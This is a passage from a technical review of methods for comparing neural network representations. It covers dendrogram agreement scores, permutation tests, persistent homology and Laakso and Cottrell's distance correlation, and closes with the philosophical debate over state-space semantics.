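The result for vowels is harder to explain, since nothing in Rosenberg's network referred to the mouth. He examined the result further with factor analysis, which describes many correlated variables in terms of a few underlying ones. For ten simple vowels, three factors, which he interpreted as lowness, backness and frontness, accounted for 68% of the variance.

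He then used each vowel's scores on the three factors to predict its textbook values for place and height. The correlation between predicted and textbook values was 0.96 for both. Even three factors unrelated to place or height would on average explain a third of the variance among ten vowels, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.58, but 0.96 is far higher.

The network's mistakes showed a similar but weaker pattern. It seldom confused vowels with consonants, and the vowels it confused tended to be close in place and height. The corresponding correlations were 0.87 and 0.85, and neither was statistically significant.

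Rosenberg looked in the dictionary for the source of the pattern, counting how often each letter spelled each vowel. The table gives his percentages and the factor on which each vowel scored highest in the hidden layer. He treated scores below 0.55 as unreliable, and the table marks these as weak.

| Vowel in | a | e | i | o | u | y | Main factor in hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
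| father | 32.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | lowness |
| bought | 42.4 | 0 | 0 | 57.6 | 0 | 0 | lowness |
| bat | 99.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lowness |
| about (first vowel) | 24.8 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 13.5 | 0.5 | frontness |
| lute | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0 | backness |
| book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | backness |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 93.8 | 0 | backness (weak) |
| Pete | 0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 39.1 | frontness |
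| bit | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | frontness |
| bet | 6.2 | 93.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | frontness (weak) |

Vowels made in similar ways tend to be spelled with the same letters. The vowels in "lute" and "book" are both almost always spelled with "o" or "u", and the vowels in "Pete" and "bit" are often spelled with "e" or "i".

A tree built from these percentages shows how much of the hidden structure can come from spelling. With Euclidean distance and complete linkage, "lute" and "book" join first, at 5.7, followed by "father" and "bought" at 13.5. Before the last two merges, three groups remain: the first four rows of the table, the next three and the last three. They match the three factors from the hidden layer except for the first vowel of "about", whose high score on frontness Rosenberg called an anomaly. Average linkage gives less tidy groups and leaves "bat" on its own until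 the last merge.

A table of letter counts alone gives nearly the same groups as the hidden layer. Rosenberg's regressions support this for place of articulation, which the spelling percentages predicted with a correlation of 0.95. For height the correlation was 0.79, compared with the average of about 0.67 that four unrelated factors, the number he used here, would give. The hidden layer represented height better than these counts can explain. Rosenberg suggested that height may depend on several letters together. If so, a network that saw only one letter at a time should have trouble learning it.

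Given this finding, the three original networks may agree partly because they all received the same spelling statistics. A layer that did little more than preserve the similarity of its inputs would reproduce some of the tree. Even an untrained network might show part of it, since two phonemes with similar spellings activate similar input units before any learning. Neither paper reports a tree from an untrained network. Rosenberg also analysed only one trained network, so his result shows that the main division can arise without articulatory targets, but not that it does so from every random start.

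### What the averages conceal

A third network supports the main division but also shows that a tree built from averages can reveal little. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) trained a variant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units and one output unit per phoneme in each of two output groups. It learned all 2,998 of its one-syllable training words. He clustered the average hidden patterns for 65 letter–phoneme pairs, and vowels, consonants and silent letters largely fell into separate groups.

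The tree was less faithful for individual words. "Give" joined "gibe", and "pint" joined "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. Euclidean distance treats all hidden units equally, but the network's output depends on their outgoing weights, which can amplify a small difference between otherwise similar patterns. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria reports that exception words still fell into the wrong groups when he reduced the hidden layer to 30 units. Two networks could therefore produce matching trees from averaged patterns while handling exceptions differently.

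He also found that the distances among the 65 averages were nearly equal, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and doubted that clustering them made much sense. If the distances in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's networks were also nearly equal, the unexplained "differences in the details" of their trees may reflect unstable merges more than real differences between the networks.

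## Scoring the agreement between two dendrograms

Sejnowski and Rosenberg judged by eye that their three trees matched. Eleven years later, Laakso and Cottrell printed the trees of two colour-recognition networks side by side, with 31 of their 627 colour samples as leaves, and also compared the trees only by eye. They wrote that they knew of "no accepted way" to assess the similarity of dendrograms rigorously, and compared distances instead.

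By then, statisticians and biologists had been scoring the agreement between trees for more than thirty years. Sokal and Rohlf's 1962 paper on cophenetic values was called "The comparison of dendrograms by objective methods". Baker proposed another score in 1974, Robinson and Foulds in 1981, and Fowlkes and Mallows in 1983. It may still have been fair to say that none of these scores was accepted, because they measure different things and can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of trees.

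Two small trees can illustrate all of them. They come from the four points on a line used earlier, with x at 1 in network 1 and at 1.1 in network 2. Complete linkage gives:

| | Activations of w, x, y, z | Tree | Merge heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 | ((w,x),(y,z)) | 1, 1.2, 3.3 |
| Network 2 | 0, 1.1, 2.1, 3.3 | (((x,y),w),z) | 1, 2.1, 3.3 |

### Correlating merge heights

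Sokal and Rohlf's approach lists the cophenetic distance between every pair of stimuli in each tree and correlates the two lists. The formula is the earlier one for the fit of a tree to its own distances, with the second tree's cophenetic distances in place of the original distances. A score of 1 means the merge heights agree up to a change of scale and a constant shift.

Baker's gamma uses the order of merges instead of their heights. According to *Baker's Gamma correlation coefficient*, a manual page for the R package dendextend, it is the rank correlation between two lists of k, one from each tree. For each pair of stimuli, k is the largest number of groups into which one can cut the tree while keeping the pair together.

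| Pair | Cophenetic distance, tree 1 | Cophenetic distance, tree 2 | Largest k, tree 1 | Largest k, tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w–x | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 2 |
| w–y | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| w–z | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| x–y | 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x–z | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| y–z | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2 | 1 |

The cophenetic correlation between the trees is −0.13 and Baker's gamma is −0.02, so both scores indicate essentially no agreement. The name "gamma" comes from Goodman and Kruskal's coefficient, (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of comparisons between two pairs of stimuli that both trees put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. That formula gives exactly 0 for these trees, while dendextend computes a Spearman correlation, which treats ties differently. A paper that reports "Baker's gamma" should state which formula it used.

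Baker's gamma does not depend on the size of the gaps between merges. If two groups join far above all the other merges in one network's dendrogram but only just above them in the other's, this difference can affect the cophenetic correlation but not Baker's gamma. That is an advantage when the merge heights are noisy and a drawback when a wide gap is the main evidence that the groups are real.

Both scores also give most of their weight to the top of the tree. When a group of p stimuli joins a group of q, that merge sets the value for pq pairs. In a tree with 79 leaves, like NETtalk's, a top division into 40 and 39 would set 1,560 of the 3,081 values. Two such trees could score well because they share that division, even if they differ below it.

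### Counting shared pairs and shared groups

Fowlkes and Mallows cut both trees into k groups and count pairs of stimuli. Let a be the number of pairs that share a group in the first tree, b the number that do so in the second, and s the number that do so in both. Their index is

Bₖ = s / √(ab).

Bₖ runs from 0 to 1, and a researcher can calculate it for every k from 2 to m − 1, where m is the number of stimuli. With k = 2, the first tree gives {w,x} and {y,z}, which group two pairs together, so a = 2. The second gives {w,x,y} and {z}, which group three pairs together, so b = 3. Only w and x are together in both trees, so B₂ = 1/√6, or about 0.41. With k = 3, the trees share no pair, so B₃ = 0.

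Chance alone would give a value of 0.41 here, so it should not be read as partial agreement. Randomly reassigning the labels produces ab/N shared pairs on average, where N is the total number of pairs, which here is 2 × 3/6 = 1. For this reason, dendextend's *Bk_plot* shows the observed index at each k with the value expected for unrelated trees and the threshold for statistical significance.

The adjusted Rand index builds this correction into the score:

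ARI = (s − ab/N) / [(a + b)/2 − ab/N].

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. For the two trees it is 0 at k = 2 and −0.2 at k = 3. The correction for chance matters most when a cut produces groups of very unequal size, as single linkage often does. If two trees of 79 stimuli each split off a single outlier at the top, and the outliers are different stimuli, B₂ is 0.97 even though the trees disagree about which stimulus is the outlier, whereas the adjusted Rand index is −0.01.

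Either index compares two trees at a single cut. It doesn't measure how the groups are arranged above the cut or how they divide below it, so a single value captures little of the hierarchy. Plotting the index against k recovers some of this information and shows whether the trees agree on their broad divisions, their fine ones or both.

Robinson and Foulds's count, which biologists use for evolutionary trees, covers every level at once. Let A and B be the sets of groups in the two trees, leaving out single leaves and the group containing everything. The distance is the number of groups found in only one tree:

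RF = |A \ B| + |B \ A|.

Network 1's tree contains {w,x} and {y,z}, and network 2's contains {x,y} and {w,x,y}. The trees share none of these clusters, so the distance is 4, the maximum, 2(m − 2), for binary trees with four leaves.

Software often counts splits, which are the divisions of the leaves in two made by removing one branch, instead of groups. Smith warns in *Extending the Robinson-Foulds metric* that the two counts differ. For example, the trees ((a,b),(c,d)) and (((a,b),c),d) both contain the split between {a,b} and {c,d}. Their other splits only separate single leaves, so the distance in splits is 0. The distance in groups is 2, because {c,d} occurs only in the first tree and {a,b,c} only in the second. Groups are the right thing to count in a dendrogram because it has a definite top.

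CRAN's *Partition distances*, a guide to software for comparing evolutionary trees, lists several weaknesses of the measure: it has few possible values, it treats all splits as equally informative, and it counts a group that almost matches the same as one that doesn't match at all. In a chain of 79 leaves that join one at a time, moving the innermost leaf to the outside changes every group. This raises the distance from 0 to its maximum of 154, even though the other 78 leaves keep their arrangement.

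The table collects the scores for the two small trees.

| Score | Value | Average with random labels | Perfect agreement | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cophenetic correlation | −0.13 | 0 | 1 | Overall scale of the merge heights |
| Baker's gamma (rank correlation) | −0.02 | 0 | 1 | Size of the gaps between merges |
| Fowlkes–Mallows, k = 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | Everything except one cut |
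| Adjusted Rand, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Everything except one cut |
| Robinson–Foulds | 4 | 3.3 | 0 | Merge heights and near misses |

### Testing a score against shuffled labels

A score needs a baseline, and for most of these measures the baseline depends on the shapes of the trees. The label permutation test finds it by simulation:

1. Score the two trees.
2. Shuffle the stimulus labels on one tree, leaving its shape and merge heights alone.
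3. Score the trees again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, perhaps 999.
5. Divide one plus the number of shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels by one plus the total number of shuffles.

The result is the p-value, the probability of a score at least this good if the labels on the two trees were unrelated. With 999 shuffles, it can't be lower than 0.001.

Four stimuli have only 24 possible orderings, so one can check them all. Sixteen give the two small trees a cophenetic correlation at least as high as the observed −0.13, so the p-value is 0.67. The highest correlation any ordering gives is 0.34, because one tree consists of two pairs and the other is a chain. A score well below 1 may therefore reflect differences in the trees' shapes as much as differences in which stimuli they group together.

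Small sets of stimuli can't produce strong evidence even when the trees match perfectly. If both trees pair a with b at height 2 and c with d at height 2.5, four of the 24 orderings reproduce the cophenetic distances exactly, so the p-value is 0.17. For the Robinson–Foulds distance it is 0.33, because swapping the heights of the two pairs doesn't change that score. *Simulation of Random Dendrograms and Comparison Tests* shows more generally, using simulation experiments, that the significance of a comparison depends greatly on which description of the tree the score uses. Trying several scores and reporting the most significant one would overstate the evidence.

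The test is also easy to pass, because it only checks for evidence that two trees are not completely unrelated, and trees from networks trained on the same task seldom are. A shared top division can be enough. To test the lower branches, a researcher can shuffle labels only within the top groups. For NETtalk, that would mean exchanging vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. To support Sejnowski and Rosenberg's claim of "the same hierarchies", the agreement must still be greater than chance in this version of the test.

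A permutation test estimates the score expected by chance, and splitting the data can estimate the highest score the measurements allow. *Stability of a hierarchical clustering* describes randomly dividing a data set in half, clustering each half and comparing both results with the clustering of the whole. For trees built from class averages, one would split the examples of each class in half and build a tree from each half, using the same network. If those two trees correlate at 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between two networks is about as much agreement as the measurements can show.

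### Nearly equal distances, different trees

The agreement score for the two small trees is no better than chance, even though the distances they were built from correlate at 0.997. An even smaller example shows why. Suppose three stimuli, x, y and z, have activations of 0, 1.00 and 2.05 in one network and 0, 1.05 and 2.05 in the other.

| | x–y | y–z | x–z | First merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.05 | x with y |
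| Network 2 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.05 | y with z |

The two networks' distances correlate at 0.996, but their complete-linkage cophenetic distances correlate at −0.5. Clustering joins the closest pair first, and a difference of 0.05 determines which pair that is. The next-closest pair then gets a cophenetic distance of 2.05, almost twice its actual distance.

The correlation of −0.5 does not measure how large the disagreement is. A tree of three stimuli has one low cophenetic distance and two equal high ones, so any two such trees correlate at either 1 or −0.5. Single linkage also gives −0.5 here, although none of its cophenetic distances changes by more than 0.05, because correlation ignores the scale of the merge heights. Under single linkage, no cophenetic distance can change by more than the largest change in the original distances, but complete linkage does not guarantee this. Reporting the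 differences in merge heights as well would show whether a correlation of −0.5 comes from a small change or a large one.

In a larger tree, a disagreement like this can have little effect on the score. Suppose we add a fourth stimulus, v, with activation 10 in both networks. It joins last in both trees, at height 10, and the cophenetic correlation rises from −0.5 to 0.99, even though the trees still disagree about x, y and z. When all four labels are shuffled, a quarter of the orderings score at least as high as the real one. When only x, y and z are shuffled, every ordering does, so the high score is no evidence that the trees agree about those three.

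A low score therefore calls for the resampling checks described earlier, which would flag the branch that joins x and y as unstable.

### Different distances, identical trees

The reverse failure is harder to detect, because no resampling of the trees will reveal it. Four stimuli have these distances in two networks:

| | a–b | c–d | a–c | b–d | a–d | b–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
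| Network 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |

In both networks, a and b join at height 2, and c and d join at 2.5. The two pairs then join at 4 under single linkage, 4.5 under complete linkage and 4.25 under average linkage. Under each of these linkages, the two networks have identical trees, so every score in this section indicates perfect agreement. Ward linkage also gives identical trees, because the centres of the two pairs are equally far apart in both networks.

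But the networks relate the two pairs to each other in opposite ways. Suppose that a and b are a small and a large animal, and c and d are a small and a large vehicle. Network 1 puts the small animal closer to the small vehicle, as if size mattered across both categories, while Network 2 puts it closer to the large vehicle. The four animal–vehicle distances in Network 1 correlate at −1 with those in Network 2.

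A dendrogram can't show this difference, because it replaces all the distances between two merging groups with one height. In the example it replaces four distances, and any consistent arrangement of one group relative to the other is lost. Two networks could therefore produce the same tree whether or not they share such an arrangement.

The distance correlation score doesn't make the problem obvious either. Over all six distances it is 0.91, because in both networks the distances within the pairs are short and those between the pairs are long. The disagreement shows up only when the comparison is restricted to the distances between the pairs, which can be read from the distance matrix but not from the tree.

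### Comparing the dendrograms of 200 ResNets

In *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024) applied a tree score to three sets of 200 modern networks. Two sets, ResNets (deep image-recognition networks with connections that skip layers) and simpler convolutional networks, were trained on small photographs in ten classes. The third set, fully connected networks, was trained on handwritten digits. They recorded hidden activations for the same 100 test images in every network and built a tree for each network with Ward linkage. They then cut every tree into ten groups and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the groupings between networks.

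More accurate networks had more similar groupings. Abel and colleagues sorted the networks into accuracy bands three percentage points wide and compared each band's accuracy with its average index. Accuracy accounted for 60% of the variance among the ResNet bands, 52% for the convolutional networks and 97% for the fully connected ones. These percentages are probably higher than they would be for single pairs of networks, because averaging within bands removes the variation between pairs. They also print trees showing that five accurate ResNets look much more alike than five randomly chosen ones.

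These results are poor evidence about independently trained networks. Abel and colleagues state that all their models had a fixed initialisation and differed only in learning rate, momentum and weight decay, which control how training adjusts the weights. The ResNets had already been fully trained on the same photographs and received only two more passes through them. All 200 probably began from the same pretrained weights, though the paper does not say so outright. If so, the accurate ResNets may have similar trees because they are slightly altered copies of one network, and the inaccurate ones may be those that large training steps moved furthest from it.

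Cutting each tree into ten groups causes a second difficulty because the images also came from ten classes. The later layers of accurate networks tend to form one cluster per class, so accurate networks will agree more with each other almost automatically. Abel and colleagues found that agreement with the true classes also rose with accuracy, which explained 92% of the variance in that agreement among the ResNets. The cut also discards how the ten groups join together and any structure within them, so the claim that the networks share a hierarchical "microstructure" rests on the printed trees and can't be supported by the index.

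The paper's main comparison uses random walks rather than trees. It converts each network's distances into the probabilities of a walk that is more likely to step between nearby stimuli, and then measures the difference between the resulting tables. After mapping the fully connected networks into a low-dimensional space, Abel and colleagues found that the ten most accurate were on average only 8% as far apart as networks in general. The figure was 23% when they compared raw distances and 37% when they compared weights. Networks with similar accuracy thus resembled each other more in their relations among stimuli than in their weights, even though they probably all started from the same initial weights.

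### From merge heights to topology

Abel and colleagues also used persistent homology, a method from topology that is closely related to dendrograms. It links every two stimuli whose distance is at most ε, and ε gradually increases from zero. At first each stimulus is a separate component. As ε grows, links join the components until only one remains. The zero-dimensional part of persistent homology records the value of ε at which each component merges into another.

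Those values are the merge heights of single linkage, because two components join as soon as the smallest distance between them reaches ε. For activations 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, components merge at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, as in the single-linkage tree built earlier. The record, called a persistence diagram, keeps the heights but not the names of the stimuli. In the near-tie example, it contains 1.00 and 1.05 for both networks, so the two diagrams are identical and the spurious disagreement disappears. But a network that groups cats with dogs can have the same diagram as one that groups cats with lorries, so matching diagrams can't show that two networks group the same stimuli together.

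Persistent homology adds information about loops, which no dendrogram records. A loop appears when links form a ring of stimuli and disappears when further links fill it in. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) argue that loops can distinguish systems whose distances look alike. They sampled 1,000 points from a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and flattened them onto a ring. The distance matrices before and after flattening had a rank correlation of 0.986, although a torus has two independent loops and a ring has only one.

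Loops don't, however, distinguish the two networks with identical trees of a, b, c and d. In network 1, links of length 4 or less form the ring a–c–d–b, which fills in at 4.5. In network 2 they form the ring a–d–c–b, which appears and fills in at the same two values, so the diagrams match again. The difference shows only in which stimuli are neighbours on the ring. Brown and Farivar trace loops back to the stimuli on them, but their numerical test compares only the diagrams.

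That test repeatedly resamples the stimuli, computes a diagram for each system from each sample, and checks whether diagrams from the same system are more alike than they would be if shuffled between systems. Brown and Farivar applied it to responses to 92 images, from brain scans of four people and electrode recordings in two monkeys. An earlier study had found the distances in the two species highly comparable, but the new test showed a significant difference in both clusters and loops (p < 0.001). All six layers they tested of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, also differed from the human data.

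The difference between species could partly come from the measurements. Brown and Farivar's distances depend on the correlation between response patterns, and noise pushes correlations towards zero, which moves the distances towards √2. Scans and electrodes have different amounts of noise, so they could produce different merge heights even if the underlying geometry were the same. In artificial networks, doubling all of a layer's activations doubles every Euclidean merge height, so one should put the distances on a common scale before comparing diagrams.

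In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte compared networks trained from different seeds, which Brown and Farivar did not do. They used ten copies of a nine-layer image-recognition network and 62 images of objects. Their method, published in 2024, keeps the labels of the stimuli. It sets every distance below a lower threshold l to 0, every distance above an upper threshold u to 1, and every distance d in between to (d − l)/(u − l). As the thresholds approach each other, the result becomes a record of only which stimuli are neighbours. A cut through a single-linkage tree reduces this further to a record of which stimuli are connected, either directly or through others.

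To test how much information the distances can lose, Lin and Kriegeskorte held out one network at a time and tried to identify each of its layers by matching it to the average of the other nine. With little added noise, the thresholded distances identified layers about as well as the full ones. With more noise, the versions that kept most of the original distances did significantly better. Versions that kept only the closest neighbours could also do significantly worse. Much of the detail in a distance matrix is therefore unnecessary for recognising the same layer in a network with a different seed, but discarding it did not improve accuracy.

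## Comparing the distances directly: Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell avoided the instability of dendrograms by correlating the distances directly instead of comparing trees. They published the method in 1998, with a longer version in 2000, and tested it on networks that learned to name colours.

### The distance correlation score

For each network, the researcher lists the m(m − 1)/2 Euclidean distances among the same m stimuli, using the same order so that corresponding entries refer to the same pair of stimuli. The researcher then computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists, using the earlier formula for the cophenetic correlation with the second network's distances in place of the cophenetic distances.

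The result is the distance correlation score, which differs from the statistic usually called "distance correlation". In the two-unit network, the distances between stimuli A, B and C were 5, 4 and 3, and doubling the first unit's activation changed them to 7.2, 4 and 6. The score between the two versions is 0.37, although both compute the same function.

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a layer's activation space doesn't change the distances, so it doesn't change the score. Enlarging the whole space multiplies every distance by the same number, which doesn't change the correlation either. Laakso and Cottrell list these four invariances, but adding a constant to every distance also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the stimuli form the same shape in both networks. For example, a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and one with sides 13, 14 and 15 score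 1, although the first has a right angle and the second is nearly equilateral.

The number of distances can make a score look more precise than it is. The 627 stimuli give 196,251 distances, but in a layer of three units these are all computed from only 1,881 activations. A standard significance test would treat the distances as independent and so overstate the evidence. Shuffling one network's stimulus labels, as in the permutation test for trees, avoids this.

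### Four ways to encode a colour

The stimuli were 627 colour samples, each measured with a spectrophotometer at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 of these readings per sample and trained networks to classify the samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each colour had its own output unit, so the targets for the five colours were all equally far from one another.

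They gave different networks different encodings of the same samples, which they compared to species with different sensory systems.

| Encoding | Input units | How it represents a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | One number between 0 and 1 for each reading |
| Binary | 96 | Each reading as an eight-digit binary number |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading spread over five units, with the strongest response in the units tuned closest to its value |
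| Sequential | 3 | The sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit |

The sequential encoding contains no measurements of light. A network can still learn from it because the list was sorted by colour, starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows. But distances in the encoding are a poor guide to distances in the list. Samples 459 and 460 are neighbours in the list but 0.91 apart in the encoding, because the last digit falls from 9 to 0, while samples 245 and 345 are only 0.1 apart.

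For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random initial weights. They trained on 523 samples, used the other 104 to decide when to stop, and then compared the distances among all 627.

Any two networks with the same encoding scored above 0.87. Pairs with different encodings scored above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential encoding.

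The agreement is more surprising the more the encodings differ. Input distances in the real and Gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1, so these networks received stimuli with almost the same geometry. The binary encoding is a better test, because its input distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the other two. The hidden layers agreed more closely than the inputs did, so training had made the networks more alike. Only the sequential encoding had input distances almost unrelated to the others, and it produced the lowest agreement.

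The trees also changed with training. The trees built from the real, binary and Gaussian inputs mixed greens with other colours, but those built from the hidden layers grouped the colours much as people do.

### Networks of different widths

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. They used all 61 readings for the real encoding and a variant of the sequential encoding, and they stopped training sooner. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The table gives the average scores for the rest.

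| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Between networks with 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Between ten networks with 5 hidden units | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Between hidden layer and input, 3 to 10 units | 0.232 | 0.333 |
| Between hidden layer and input, 5 units | 0.202 | 0.325 |

Networks of different widths agreed about as well as networks of the same width.

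Laakso and Cottrell correctly take the low scores against the inputs as evidence that the hidden layers did not simply copy the inputs, but a layer can get a low score without reorganising its inputs very much. In the original sequential code, the hundreds digit largely determines the colour. If a network ignored the other two digits and its hidden distances followed the differences in the hundreds digit, those distances would correlate with the input distances at only about 0.3.

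Laakso and Cottrell report in a single sentence that networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential encoding scored only about 0.3 against each other. They think the most likely reason is the shorter training, but they did not test this by training the same networks for longer.

This result affects how to interpret the 0.934. All the networks learned the same five categories. If both groups had gathered the colours into five tight, well-separated clusters, the score between the groups would usually have been well above 0.3, because both would have placed samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours far apart. At least one group therefore probably had not formed such clusters. Yet the distances were almost perfectly consistent across networks within each group, so much of that consistency must come from their shared encoding rather than from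 the categories they learned.

The main evidence that networks with different "sensory systems" come to represent colours alike is therefore the result for the binary encoding in the first experiment.

### High scores without agreement about who resembles whom

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the colour experiments and obtained similar results. He then tested the score on networks that recognise faces, using two collections of photographs. CAFE has eight photographs of each of ten people, with varying expressions. The Yale collection has 11 of each of 15 people and also varies the lighting. Each person had a separate output unit.

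For each collection, he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller ones, five at each width from 5 to 25 units. He computed Laakso and Cottrell's score over all the images, along with two narrower ones. The first uses only the distances between people, measured between each person's average activation vectors. The second uses only the distances among images of the same person, computing a correlation for each person and then averaging over people.

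| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among all images | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between people's averages | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Among images of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

(For the within-person score of the smaller CAFE networks, Townsend's table has 0.08 and his text has 0.06.)

The smaller networks scored 0.83 and 0.74 overall, but their representations showed almost no agreement about which people resemble each other. Even so, Townsend's networks identified between 91% and 99% of the test images correctly.

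The gap arises because learning categories predictably changes distances. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, measured this in networks with three hidden units, using 12 lines of different lengths. They first trained each network to reproduce its input and recorded the distances between hidden patterns. They then trained it to sort the lines into short, medium and long while still reproducing them. In almost every case, lines in the same category moved closer together and lines in different categories moved farther apart, under all six ways of encoding the lines.

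Harnad and colleagues give several reasons. Learning to reproduce the input had spread the patterns as far apart as possible, so patterns in the same category had to move closer together. The output units could only separate the categories with flat boundaries, and patterns often had to move to make that possible. Finally, the training rule moved the patterns nearest a boundary the most.

Two face networks will thus both have short distances between images of the same person and longer distances between images of different people. The distance correlation score counts this shared division as agreement. Suppose that a share p of all pairs are within a category, that the distances for the other pairs are larger by g, and that each network adds its own independent variation with standard deviation σ. The division contributes p(1 − p)g² to the variance of the distances, and the expected score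 is approximately

p(1 − p)g² / [p(1 − p)g² + σ²].

The CAFE collection has 80 images, eight of each of ten people. Of the 3,160 pairs of images, 280 (8.9%) show the same person, 28 for each person. If g is 1 and σ is 0.14, the expected score is 0.081/(0.081 + 0.020), or about 0.80, even though the two networks agree only on which images show the same person.

With the same g and σ, the formula gives 0.74 for the Yale collection, where 825 of the 13,530 pairs are two images of the same person. Townsend measured 0.83 and 0.74. The close match shows that agreement about category membership is enough to produce scores of this size. It does not show that his networks work this way, because σ is an illustrative value and real distances that share a stimulus are not independent.

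Shared outliers can cause the same problem as categories. If both networks place the same image farther from the other 79 by 1, with the same σ and no other agreement, the expected score is about 0.55, which makes the networks look moderately similar.

Suppose that two colour networks each have three hidden units with activations from 0 to 1, and that training pushes each colour into its own corner of the cube of possible activation vectors, so that samples of the same colour have identical vectors. If the networks use the same five corners but assign the colours to them at random, their average score would be between 0.81 and 0.87, depending on which corners they use. Real clusters are not this tight, but the calculation shows that colour scores above 0.8, or even 0.87, are also weak evidence that the networks agree on which colours are similar.

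Laakso and Cottrell do not report a score for the distances between colour averages, which would address this more directly, though five colours provide only ten such distances. Townsend provides some support for their interpretation. He analysed a wide range of other colour networks and reports that their hidden layers had a consistent structure, which also matched human judgements of colour.

It is less clear why his 80-unit face networks agreed so much better about people than the smaller ones did. Unlike the 80-unit networks, the smaller ones differed in width from those he compared them with. But Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks agreed well across widths, so this may not be the main reason.

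Wide layers may also get more of their geometry from the photographs. Before training, each hidden unit responds to a random mixture of pixels. If the n units were linear and their weights followed a normal distribution, the squared distance between two images would typically deviate from its expected value by a fraction √(2/n), which is 63% for five units and 16% for 80. Different networks with wide layers therefore start with similar distances between images, and training may preserve much of that similarity. Comparing untrained networks of each width would show how much of the agreement was present before learning.

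### The argument about meaning

Laakso and Cottrell developed their score to defend state-space semantics, Churchland's theory of meaning, against Fodor and Lepore's objection about matching the dimensions of two spaces.

This objection works best against an early version of the theory. As Townsend recounts, Churchland at first suggested that each dimension of the space measures a feature of the input, so a pattern's meaning depended on its exact coordinates. By 1998 he held that meaning depends on where a pattern lies relative to others. He imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. In each network, the average patterns for the four families are the corners of a solid. If the two solids have the same shape, the networks represent the families in the same way, even if one solid is turned or moved relative to the other.

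Churchland also proposed his own score for comparing the solids. For each edge, it divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, and then subtracts the average of these fractions from 1:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′).

The formula can give very different results from a correlation. If a triangle's sides are 1, 1.1 and 1.2 in one network and the corresponding sides are 1.2, 1.1 and 1 in the other, the formula gives 0.94, although the shortest side in one is the longest in the other and the correlation is −1. If one network's distances are double the other's, the formula gives 0.67 and the correlation is 1. Townsend compared the two methods, found they could be inconsistent, and preferred Laakso and Cottrell's because it was more sensitive to structure.

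Churchland used Laakso and Cottrell's results, rather than his own formula, to answer Fodor and Lepore. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he met part of the challenge, because one can define similarity between networks of very different structure, but a full theory of meaning based on similarity is much harder to develop.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) gave two kinds of reply in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. They first argued that similarity of meaning would be little use even if Churchland could define it, because a theory of meaning should specify when sentences are true. Being in a deathbed coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. A theory of meaning should also explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their words, and how beliefs and desires lead to action. Similarity is too loose for this, because any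 two things are similar in some respect, and it matters which respect. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, however similar it looks.

This objection applies to any theory that replaces sameness of meaning with similarity, so no score could overcome it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most connectionists who favour similarity-based accounts respond by rejecting some of these demands. Fodor and Lepore anticipated this response and were unimpressed, because supporters of the new theory would be giving up the old problems about meaning without specifying which new ones it would solve.

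In their other reply, which is about the score itself, Fodor and Lepore distinguish a neural space, in which each dimension is the activity of one neuron, from a semantic space, in which each dimension is a property that someone might believe a thing to have. Laakso and Cottrell compare neural spaces. Fodor and Lepore think this addresses how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, whereas the original problem was how people with different beliefs can share concepts.

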